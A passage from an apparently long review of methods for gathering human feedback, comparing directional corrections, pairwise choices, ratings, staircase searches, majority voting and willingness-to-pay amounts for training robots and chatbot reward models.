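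A robot can also work out the size of a correction itself. *ORPA* (Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback such as "too left" with feedback that also included an amount. A simulated robot passing a cube from one arm to the other recovered from errors 92.3% of the time with direction alone and 91.7% with both. In the more delicate task of fitting a peg into a target, the figures were 80.3% and 84.7%. The robot had learned to choose the size of a correction from its camera images and the position of its arms. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), human corrections set the range within which a robot may adjust its movements, and the robot finds the right adjustment by trial and error.

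*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for asking about size. A person watches a robot fail and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model turns this into a direction, a time and one of three sizes ("slightly", "more" or "much"). After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the arm picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 attempts. With one sentence of correction for each run of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30. When GPT-5 mini, an AI model, wrote corrections in the same form from videos of simulated failures, it fixed none of them.

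Kwon and colleagues suggest that people contribute a good sense of how large a correction should be and when to make it. But the researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so lay people might do worse. They also did not test corrections that left out the size, so the timing may have mattered more than the size.

Size probably matters more in this system because the robot reuses the same correction on every attempt, whereas a player in Jin and colleagues' games could say "up", watch the next flight and then say "down". A fixed correction can also harm attempts that would have succeeded without it. When Kwon and colleagues applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed 5 of the 9 failures but made 8 of the 41 successes fail.

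There is also some evidence that directions can work better than pairwise comparisons. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people taught a robot arm either by choosing between two movements or by watching one and saying something like "move farther from the stove". Learning from these remarks earned ratings 23.9% higher on average and was 11.3% more time-efficient. However, a remark about the stove also suggests that the person cares more about distance from the stove than about, say, speed, so the gain may have come from people naming what to change. In *QuickLAP* (2025), adding words to physical pushes more than halved the error in what a robot learned about a person's goals, which supports this explanation.

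### Giving directions in words

A machine may respond to a correction without following its direction. *RoboThink* (2026) describes a robot system that changed its movement when given a written correction, but moved the same way when given the opposite correction. The paper's new system reversed its movement when the correction was reversed. People may also have to repeat themselves if a robot uses a correction once and then discards it. The system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) avoids this by storing each spoken correction as a reusable rule.

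Researchers have begun to use directions with language models too. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) presents a system that helps people choose a language model. It treats a short remark such as "I need a cheap model" as a direction and combines it with the person's earlier pairwise choices. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows how to train a model on written comments without first turning them into scores.

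Wrong directions are a risk here too. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that learn from full written critiques may learn to follow those critiques even when they are wrong. But in *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), code-writing models were generally robust to feedback that pointed the wrong way.

A model may change its behaviour in the requested direction but by too much or too little. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) tested this by asking language models to change qualities of a text, such as its formality and reading difficulty. The models often changed the text by the wrong amount and altered other qualities as well. Specifying the request on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only slightly. The tests used models such as GPT-4.1, and newer models may do better. If raters find the ibuprofen refusal too cautious and a developer tells the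 chatbot to be "less cautious", the developer would still have to check how much the reply changed, and whether it also became longer or less polite, before asking the raters again.

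## Can repeated answers about direction recover a magnitude?

A developer who knows only that people want a "less cautious" chatbot can still find out roughly how much less. The developer can count how many people give each answer, change the chatbot and ask again, or let a group vote its level of caution up or down until the votes balance. All three methods need many answers to replace a single number, so they are worth using only if people can give a direction more easily or reliably than a number.

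### From shares to distances

In 1927 Thurstone proposed a way to turn choices into distances, based on the idea that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose two replies have true qualities $w_A$ and $w_B$. Each time a rater compares them, the rater perceives the difference $w_A - w_B$ plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The rater chooses A if the perceived difference is above zero, which happens with probability

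$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_A - w_B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Reading the formula backwards gives the distance. If 73% of choices favour A, the gap between the replies is about 0.61σ.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Each reply has a strength s, and people choose A with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^R$ turns this into the formula that developers use to train reward models, and solving it for the gap gives

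$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so the gap is on a "log-odds" scale. If A's share is 73%, the odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the gap is about 1.

Both models depend on people being inconsistent or disagreeing. If everyone always chose the better reply, a tiny gap and an enormous one would both produce a 100% share. The models therefore measure gaps in units of noise, so careless raters make every gap look smaller. For example, if the true gap is 2, attentive raters will choose A 88% of the time. If a third of the raters choose at random, the share falls to 75% and the estimated gap to 1.1. Separately, a large majority may reflect wide agreement rather than strong feeling.

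Choice shares can still work well in practice. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains how researchers use the Bradley-Terry model to place texts on a scale, for example by how negative a campaign advertisement is. It also cites a 2017 study by Carlson and Montgomery in which scores inferred from annotators' comparisons were more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

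Comparisons between replies never show whether any of them is good enough, because they depend only on the gaps between scores, which stay the same if every score rises by 10. The direction question does better because raters compare the reply with the level they prefer. Suppose a developer can set a chatbot's caution from 0 to 10 and asks raters to choose between "more" and "less". At setting 9, 84% say "less", and at setting 8, 69% do. If preferred levels follow a bell curve, these settings are 1 and 0.5 standard deviations above its middle, so the middle is at setting 7, where half the raters would say "less". The developer can infer that caution should fall by two settings from 9, although no rater gave a number. This relies on the shape of the curve, so the developer should check by asking about setting 7 too.

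### When everyone chooses the same reply

If 19 of 20 people choose A, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is ln(19/1), or 2.9. If all 20 choose A, the formula divides by zero. A larger gap always fits a unanimous result better. A gap of 3 would produce that result 38% of the time, a gap of 5 would do so 87% of the time, and a gap of 10 would do so 99.9% of the time. The result still rules out small gaps, because a gap below about 1.8 would produce it less than 5% of the time.

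In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the journal version of the research on comparing and scoring described earlier, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) prove that the worst-case error has no upper limit unless researchers assume a maximum score. Statisticians routinely make this assumption. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), for example, limits the scores to keep choice probabilities away from 0 and 1. When everyone gives the same answer about a pair, the estimated gap then depends heavily on the maximum the researchers chose.

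A better solution is to add replies of intermediate quality. If 88% prefer A to B and 88% prefer B to C, each gap is about 2, so the gap between A and C is about 4. The developer would learn much less by asking people to compare A directly with C, because about 98% would choose A.

But long chains of comparisons accumulate errors. Shah and colleagues prove that if people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the worst-case total error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items. It grows only as fast as the square if people compare every possible pair, or compare every item with the same central one. In three crowd experiments with 140 workers each, chains generally gave the worst estimates and comparing all pairs gave the best.

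Comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 4,950 comparisons, too many for most budgets. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, simulated listening tests in which a program used the answers so far to choose the next pair. Their own procedure reached the right ranking fastest. Among the established procedures, a Bayesian method gave the most robust scores.

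### Asking again after each change

If the developer can adjust the chatbot between questions, one person's directions can be enough to find a level. Suppose the rater's preferred level of caution is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The developer always tests the middle of the remaining range:

| Level tested | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | More | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | Less | 50 to 75 |
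| 62.5 | Less | 50 to 62.5 |
| 56.25 | More | 56.25 to 62.5 |
| 59.4 | More | 59.4 to 62.5 |

Each correct answer about direction halves the remaining range, so five narrow 100 points to about 3. Most people could not be nearly that precise if they gave a single number. The listeners in Miller's review could sort tones into about six categories, which would correspond to bands of about 17 points on this scale.

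As with Jin and colleagues' cutting-plane method, one wrong answer can ruin the result. If the rater mistakenly says "less" at 50, all the later answers will correctly be "more", and the search will end between 46.9 and 50, at least 10 points too low. Even if each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all five will be right only 59% of the time.

If a rater gives one wrong answer, the later answers push the search back towards the level where the mistake happened, and it ends right beside that level. A rater who can't tell 59.4 from 60 may well get the fifth question wrong, but the result will be off by only a few points. Pressing the wrong key when the reply is far too timid causes a much larger error, because the search then ends near that timid level.

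Staircase procedures avoid this by moving up or down in steps without discarding anything. The statisticians Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described one in 1948 for testing explosives. Experimenters dropped a weight on a sample, then lowered the drop height for the next sample if the first exploded and raised it if the first didn't. In 1971 Harry Levitt reviewed versions of the method for hearing research, where the experimenter makes a sound quieter after the listener detects it and louder after a miss.

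Suppose a developer starts the chatbot at 90 and moves it 10 points at a time, and the rater prefers 63. The chatbot moves to 80, 70 and 60, then alternates between 60 and 70. Averaging the levels at which the direction reversed gives 65, and smaller steps would improve the estimate. If the rater mistakenly says "more" at 80, the chatbot returns to 90 and the search takes two extra answers, but it still ends up alternating between 60 and 70.

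This rule settles where "more" and "less" are equally likely, which is a sensible definition of a preferred level. Levitt also described rules that settle elsewhere. For example, if the experimenter makes a sound quieter only after two correct answers in a row, but louder after every mistake, the procedure settles where two correct answers in a row happen half the time. Each answer then has a chance of being correct equal to the square root of 0.5, or about 71%.

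Raters in a chatbot staircase may judge each reply against the previous one, which is always slightly more or less cautious. Experimenters often deal with this by running two staircases at once, one starting high and one starting low, and switching between them at random. The developer would also need replies at known levels of caution, which language models don't reliably produce.

### Voting up or down

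When many people share one chatbot, they can vote on each change. Suppose five people have preferred levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the chatbot starts at 10. Four vote "down" and one votes "up", so it moves down. At 3.5, the majority still votes "down", by three to two. At 2.5, the majority votes "up", also by three to two. The chatbot settles at the median, 3, where two people want more, two want less and one wants no change.

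If the same people state their preferred levels and the developer averages them, the result is 6, which is higher than four of the five want. The person at 20 pulls the average up. If that person had said 200, the average would have been 42, but the votes would still have settled at 3. A majority vote therefore protects the group from mistakes and exaggeration because it doesn't count how far the chatbot is from what each person wants, even when someone has a good reason to want a large change.

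The developer could also ask people for amounts and take the median of their answers, which is again 3. The argument for voting on direction therefore depends on whether people find it easier than naming an amount.

### A vote on the US budget

Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, tested a procedure of this kind with more than 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers decided how much the US government should spend on defence, on healthcare, and on transport, science and education, and how much income tax it should collect. Each worker saw the current budget and could move it a limited amount towards the one they preferred. The next workers started from the result, and the limit shrank over time so that the budget could settle.

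Garg and colleagues compared three kinds of limit. The first allowed workers to move each item up or down by a fixed amount, independently of the others. The second gave them a single allowance to divide between the items. The third also used a shared allowance, but large moves on one item used up disproportionately more of it. Three separate groups of about 200 people used each version, and each group voted on two budgets with different starting points. Another group stated their ideal budget directly and said how much they cared about each item.

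Garg and colleagues prove that the first version settles at the median preferred level for each item if people's satisfaction with one item doesn't depend on the others. In practice, all six budgets quickly converged on the same levels, which matched the median of the ideals people stated directly for every item except healthcare.

The other versions didn't give a unique answer. With the third, the two budgets within each group came together, but the three groups ended at two different results. With the second, even budgets that the same people had voted on sometimes ended at different results. To check that the budgets hadn't stopped only because the limit was shrinking, Garg and colleagues measured each move as a share of the allowed distance. Upward and downward moves nearly cancelled out in most cases, so more voters would probably not have changed the results.

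Stating an ideal budget took longer than voting on two budgets in any of the limited versions. But the people who stated an ideal also had to rate how much they cared about each item, so the difference in time isn't purely due to asking for a size instead of a direction. For every item, the most common ideal amount was the slider's starting position, the 2016 budget. The starting position probably influenced people in the limited versions too, but Garg and colleagues expect that if it affects everyone similarly, it will only slow the vote down.

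Many workers moved an item only slightly even when it was far from their stated ideal. Among those who wrote long explanations and were far from their ideal on an item, only about 40% used the full distance allowed. Garg and colleagues conclude that people are fairly indifferent over a wide range of amounts, although they will name a single ideal when asked. On average, workers moved 74% of the allowed distance on the two items they cared about most, compared with 61% on the two they cared about least.

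The workers chose how far to move within the limit, so they gave small amounts, not just directions. The experiment also doesn't show that individuals were consistent, because the group result can be stable as long as their mistakes roughly cancel out.

### How much is one answer worth?

A choice between two replies contains at most one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can contain several. If people chose by scoring both replies in their heads and picking the higher score, asking for the scores would never be worse than asking for the choice. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks, each given to 100 Mechanical Turk workers. They turned the scores into choices and counted mistakes.

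| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
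| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer mistakes when comparing than when estimating in six of the seven tasks, and finished faster in all seven. The times are for a whole set of questions, so comparing may have been faster partly because people made fewer comparisons than estimates.

Judging taglines and judging search results are the tasks most like judging a chatbot, because neither has a correct answer. For these two tasks, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing led to slightly less disagreement about search results and slightly more about taglines, where workers disagreed nearly half the time in both formats. Comparing helped most with circles and piano notes, which are similar to the weights and tones used in psychophysics.

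Some of the figures also changed between versions. In the 2014 version, Shah and colleagues reported a 46% error for scoring distances, instead of 20%, and found that comparing was slightly better than scoring for taglines.

Fewer mistakes per answer don't guarantee a better estimate of size. Thurstone's model gives an exchange rate. Suppose raters are equally noisy whether they choose the better reply or state how much better it is, and the developer knows how noisy they are. If the true gap is z times the noise, each choice is worth this fraction of a stated size:

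$$\frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,[1 - \Phi(z)]}$$

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For nearly equal replies, the fraction is 0.64, so 100 choices measure the gap about as precisely as 64 stated sizes. When the gap is twice the noise, 100 choices are only as precise as 13 stated sizes, and when it is three times the noise, they are only as precise as one or two.

Choices therefore measure small gaps well and large gaps badly. When two replies are nearly equal, choices work better than stated sizes if the errors in stated sizes are more than about 25% larger than the errors in choices. When the gap is twice the noise, the errors in stated sizes would have to be nearly three times as large as those in choices for choices to work better.

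Shah and colleagues compared choices with separate scores for each item. They prove that the error falls at the same rate in both formats as people give more answers. The better format therefore depends on how noisy each is and how widely the items differ, but not on the number of answers. If $\sigma_c$ is the noise in scores and σ the noise in comparisons, comparing has the lower worst-case error when

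$$b_u\,\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$$

and scoring has the lower worst-case error when

$$b_l\,\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$$

where $b_u$ and $b_l$ depend on σ and on the range of true qualities.

The theorem doesn't determine which format is better between these two conditions, and almost any real task would fall there. Suppose true qualities lie within one unit of comparison noise of the average. With the constants in the 2014 version, comparing is then sure to do better only if scores are about 100 times as noisy as comparisons, and scoring is sure to do better only if scores have less than a two-hundredth of the noise of comparisons. The more useful advice from 2014 is to try both formats on a few questions with known answers and measure the noise before choosing.

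Shah and colleagues also tested whether comparisons could recover sizes. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format and estimated the true values for three tasks. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores did very slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). So choices from five people could recover relative sizes about as well as numbers, or better. But the researchers supplied the scale. Comparisons alone could show that one gap between distances is twice another, but not how many miles either gap is.

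The result for distances may also reflect averaging more than judgement. The ranking from five workers' average scores had a correlation of only 0.085 with the true ranking, so about 54% of pairs were in the right order. Yet according to the journal version, individual workers' scores put 80% of pairs in the right order. A few wildly wrong distances could have distorted the averages. If so, using the median might have removed much of the advantage of comparing.

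A coarse rating scale has a further disadvantage when raters use it differently. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, show that a moderate number of ratings can put items in roughly the right order. Finding the exact order takes far more ratings, even if nobody makes mistakes, because the developer doesn't know where each person draws the line between one rating and the next. Finding the exact order from comparisons takes far fewer answers.

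### Can scores beat rankings when nobody shares a scale?

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that each person's scores can be useful beyond their order even if people use a scale in completely different ways, contrary to what many researchers believe. They assume only that each person gives better items higher scores.

Suppose a strict rater would give the better of two replies a 3 and the worse one a 1, while a generous rater would give them a 9 and an 8. Each rater scores only one reply, and a coin toss decides which. Neither rater compares the two replies, so a method that uses only each rater's ranking picks the better one half the time.

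Picking the reply with the higher score doesn't help. If the strict rater gets the better reply, it scores 3 and the worse one scores 8, so the method picks the worse reply. If the generous rater gets the better reply, it scores 9 and the worse one scores 1, so the method picks the better reply. The generous rater's reply always wins, so the method is again right half the time.

Wang and Shah's method uses the size of the gap. If the scores differ by d, it picks the higher-scoring reply with probability

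$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d}{1 + d}\right)$$

and the other reply otherwise. In the first case, the worse reply leads by 5, so the method picks the better one 8.3% of the time. In the second, the better reply leads by 8, so the method picks it 94.4% of the time. The average is 51.4%, which is slightly better than guessing.

This works for any pair of raters. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the scores that the two raters would give to a reply of a given quality, and let $x_1$ be the better reply and $x_2$ the worse one. The better reply's leads under the two possible assignments add up to

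$$[f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2)] + [f_2(x_1) - f_1(x_2)] = [f_1(x_1) - f_1(x_2)] + [f_2(x_1) - f_2(x_2)]$$

Both brackets on the right are positive, because each rater scores the better reply higher. So if the worse reply leads under one assignment, the better reply must lead by more under the other. A method that relies more on large gaps than on small ones is therefore right more than half the time.

Wang and Shah prove that the randomness is essential, since no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat guessing for every pair of raters. With more raters, choosing the reply with the higher average or median score may still do no better than guessing, whereas pairing the raters and taking a majority of the random decisions always does better. They also extend the method to longer rankings. In a shorter paper, *Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (2020), they call the view they refute a "widespread folklore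 belief".

Despite its guarantee, the randomised method can be much less accurate than simply picking the higher score. In a simulation with two raters who used the scale perfectly, picking the higher score would always have been right, while the randomised method made only about 25% fewer errors than guessing. When one rater was biased, it made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. A developer who has some idea of how raters differ would probably do better by adjusting for those differences.

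The proof is also less relevant to lay raters than it might seem. Wang and Shah had careful reviewers in mind, such as scientists reviewing conference papers, and note that in quick crowd tasks people's scores may not match their own rankings. Shah and colleagues found comparisons less noisy than scores in such tasks. Rankings are also useless in the two-rater example only because each rater sees one reply, and a rater can still answer the direction question about a single reply.

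### Combining ratings and comparisons

Developers can use ratings and comparisons together. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns from both by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. A thumbs up means the reply is better than this item, and a thumbs down means it is worse. The model estimates the imaginary item's position from the data, which puts ratings and comparisons on the same scale. A rater asked for a direction similarly compares the reply with their preferred level, except that a reply can miss that level on either side.

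Fageot and colleagues tested the model on 100 simulated items. When each comparison used as much of the budget as a rating and every item mattered equally, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of the two. Mixing helped when each comparison used more of the budget than a rating, the best items mattered most, and the program used early ratings to decide which items to compare. In the test most favourable to mixing, a comparison used eight times as much of the budget as a rating. Ratings alone or comparisons alone gave a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores, while a mixture gave more than 0.9. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget did about equally well.

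That test's budget allowed 100,000 ratings, or 1,000 per item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that collecting even several independent ratings of the same item from one person seems unrealistic. Spreading the ratings over many people would create another problem, because the model uses the same imaginary item for everyone, while real raters have different standards.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes a similar way of finding the best few items in a large pool. People start with low-effort thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then gradually switch to comparisons to separate the leading items. Goldberger and Rudi warn that a program choosing the next question can overvalue ratings, because ratings measure how good the items are on average, which reduces uncertainty about every item but doesn't help identify the best. A developer deciding how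 far to change a chatbot does need to know the overall level, which comparisons alone can't provide.

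## What goes wrong when strength of preference is never asked?

A developer who never asks how strongly people feel may train a chatbot to make many trivial improvements instead of one that matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always avoid this if it uses only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. They suggest asking people how much money a better reply would be worth to them. Their results suggest that these amounts are informative, but they did not test whether people would give the same amounts twice.

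### Two small wins and one large loss

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot, A and B, that differ on three prompts. On the first, B makes a dangerous medical error and A doesn't. On the other two, B's replies are slightly better written. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in writing is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 99.6.

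Developers face such trade-offs because training that improves some replies can make others worse. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model on comparisons and tracked 100 prompts, the model's fit to people's choices got worse on 27 of them.

Their theorem concerns any method that learns only which of two replies a person prefers for each prompt. No such method can pick the most preferred available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof has four steps:

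1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. The first model gives the better reply to prompt 1, and the second gives the better reply to prompt 2.
2. Imagine two people who agree about which reply is better for each prompt. One cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model overall. The other cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second.
3. Both people give the same answer to every comparison, so the method receives the same data from each and has to pick the same model for both.
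4. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help, because the two people would answer those identically too. But the theorem shows only that every method must fail for some preferences, not that it will fail often or that people have to give numbers. A developer could ask a rater to choose between correcting the medical error and making both improvements in writing. The rater would choose the correction, which is enough to show that A is better. The usual data don't include comparisons like this between one prompt and another.

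Direction judgements also leave out strength of preference. Suppose raters want the chatbot to be less cautious about ibuprofen and more cautious about mixing cleaning products, but the developer has one setting that affects both. The directions don't show which request matters more. Asking how large each change should be might not show it either, because a reply with a dangerous dose may need only one digit changed, while a harmless but dull reply may need a complete rewrite.

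### Choice shares don't measure importance

The Bradley-Terry model turns the share of people who choose a reply into a distance, but this distance measures how reliably people prefer one reply to another, which can be very different from how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone will choose a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. If 99% choose the better reply in both cases, the model gives both improvements a value of ln(99), or about 4.6. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no share to calculate.

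A second, weaker objection rests on Whitfill and Slocum's finding that the amounts people stated were more tightly bunched than the curve they say the Bradley-Terry model implies. But that model describes how judgements of a single pair vary, not how the gaps are spread across thousands of different pairs, so the shape of the pooled amounts is not a good test of it.

### Putting a price on a better reply

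Whitfill and Slocum asked people which of two replies they preferred and the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other one. Economists call this amount a person's willingness to pay. The training method then looks for rewards whose differences match the amounts, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the amount someone would pay to replace reply $y_i$ with reply $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$, and $r$ is the reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data this method always finds the most preferred model, provided that people state exactly what each improvement is worth to them.

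Whitfill and Slocum chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1. Mock jurors gave erratic dollar awards partly because each had a different idea of what counted as a large sum. To correct for such differences, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale. This correction doesn't help if one person's scale drifts from day to day. It also gives someone who hardly cares about any of the replies as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

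Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, judged more than 25,000 pairs of replies. They reported that adding an amount made each judgement take roughly 6–10% longer, but nobody seems to have timed them. The amounts look sensible in two examples that Whitfill and Slocum picked at random from the high and low ends. In one, a labeller gave 6.34 for getting a proper answer about data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?". In the other, a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" was given only 0.13.

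The amounts were hypothetical, so labellers could name any figure at no cost to themselves. Whitfill and Slocum cite economic research in which real and hypothetical amounts were not very different. Labellers sometimes judged each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of naming a sum of money. This is close to Stevens's magnitude estimation, in which the experimenter calls the first tone 100.

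### Are the amounts consistent?

Whitfill and Slocum report very little about consistency. Only one person judged each pair in the training data, and they don't report asking anyone the same question twice. On a small separate set, they found "congruence" of about 67% between labellers, but they don't explain how they calculated it. If it is how often two people chose the same reply, the figure is about 0.34 after correcting for chance, and it measures agreement on direction rather than size. The labellers also earned bonuses for congruence, which may have raised it.

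To show that the amounts are informative, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on amounts and another on choices, then used both to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had a 55.92% lower mean squared error. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts had been pure noise.

Mean squared error favours the model trained on amounts, because that model can learn how large a typical amount is. Suppose the stated amounts for two pairs are 1 and 2. A model trained on choices predicts 3 and 6, which has the right proportions but a mean squared error of 10. Another model predicts 1.5 for both, which doesn't show which improvement matters more, but its error is only 0.25. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts in training to match the spread of Bradley-Terry values, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. The correlation between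 predicted and stated amounts would have been a fairer test.

Even a fair test of this kind wouldn't show that amounts are as consistent as directions. A model could learn something from the average of thousands of amounts even if a labeller who chose the same reply 95% of the time named a very different amount each time.

### Did the amounts produce better models?

In the first of Whitfill and Slocum's three experiments, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could judge each model as a whole. They gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices.

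The two methods picked different models in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeller had no overall preference in 12 of these, and that the amounts picked the model the labeller preferred in 32 of the other 36. So the amounts contained information about importance that the choices lacked. But if the same person gave the amounts and the overall verdict, as the description suggests, that person may have reached the verdict by adding up the amounts, even if the amounts were arbitrary. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one because its results looked promising, so the advantage may be partly luck.

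The second experiment used a reward model in place of people. Training on its exact scores produced an average reward 50% higher than training on its choices. This shows how useful strength of preference can be when it is reported without human error.

For the third, they used the labellers' real answers to train Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
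|---|---|---|
| Ranked two replies as the labeller did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the model trained on amounts did better on the differences that mattered most and worse on style. But overall both models ranked the replies little better than chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. The results also depended heavily on how far the model could move from its starting point during training. With a looser limit, the figures in the first row became 50% and 65%, and with a tighter one both fell to 34%.

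### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Many developers let people say that a reply is slightly better or much better, which gives more information than a bare choice but less than an amount. They don't always use the extra information. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four levels of strength for its Llama 3 models, then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

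In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested whether using the levels helps. Three to five annotators compared each pair of replies, choosing from six options that ran from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other. They couldn't choose a tie, but they could say that neither reply was valid. Their agreement was 0.489 by weighted kappa, which corrects for chance but doesn't separate disagreement about direction from disagreement about strength.

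Wang and colleagues also report agreement of 0.878 after filtering. They kept the three most similar answers for each pair, removed pairs where even those were far apart, and then removed pairs where the average was close to a tie. This filtering is bound to raise agreement, so the lower figure is the better guide to what people can do.

To test whether strength of preference was useful, Wang and colleagues trained reward models in three ways. The first method ignored strength. The second aimed to make the gap in reward between two replies at least as large as the strength, scored from 1 to 3. The third weighted each pair by strength, so a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better". The reward models scored 91.5, 91.5 and 92.7 on a standard test of choosing the better reply. Chatbots trained directly on the same data in the same three ways differed little, winning 52.8%,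 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons on one benchmark.

These gains are small, but the tests didn't weight errors by their importance. Preferring dangerous medical advice lowers a reward model's score no more than preferring a spelling mistake. The benefit that Whitfill and Slocum expect from knowing the strength of preferences would therefore barely show up in these tests.

Liu and colleagues propose defining the levels exactly, so that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that reply. Their theory explains why finer answers should help. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first reply. With two options, annotators give a label of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, so one label in five is far from 0.8. If they can also answer 0.5 for a tie, they could give 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, which has the same average but much less spread. If they could answer 0.8, every label could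 be right.

They tested this on two small language models. The figures show how often the trained reward models chose the better reply on a test unlike their training data:

| Labels | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three options, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five options | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the tie option, and the two extra levels of strength added less than a percentage point. This is encouraging for a direction question with a "no change" option. But Liu and colleagues generated all the labels from another reward model and ensured that the average was always right. Real people might use "slightly better" in ways that bias the average, which the experiment couldn't detect.

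Their definition also doesn't measure how much the difference between two replies matters. If everyone would prefer the reply without the spelling mistake, that reply gets the highest possible label, the same as the reply without the medical error.

People's use of these levels may depend on who trained them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 graded comparisons through two companies. One company's annotators often said "better" or "much better", while the other's more often said "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the first company may have taught its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgements. The second company's annotators may also have had easier prompts, for which the responses differed less.

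If two people choose one reply and two choose the other, they may all find the replies about equally good, or they may feel strongly in opposite directions. A developer might choose either reply in the first case, but would want to look more closely in the second. Asking people even roughly how strong their preference is can help tell these cases apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that in 11% of the pairs in one dataset, different annotators said that opposite replies were significantly better.

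### What a group loses when nobody states a strength

Whitfill and Slocum consider one person's preferences, usually the developer's. When a chatbot has many users, the developer must also weigh some people's wishes against others'. Suppose 51 people value reply A at 0.1 and reply B at 0, while 49 people value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins a majority vote, although its average value is only 0.051 and B's is 0.49, nearly ten times as high.

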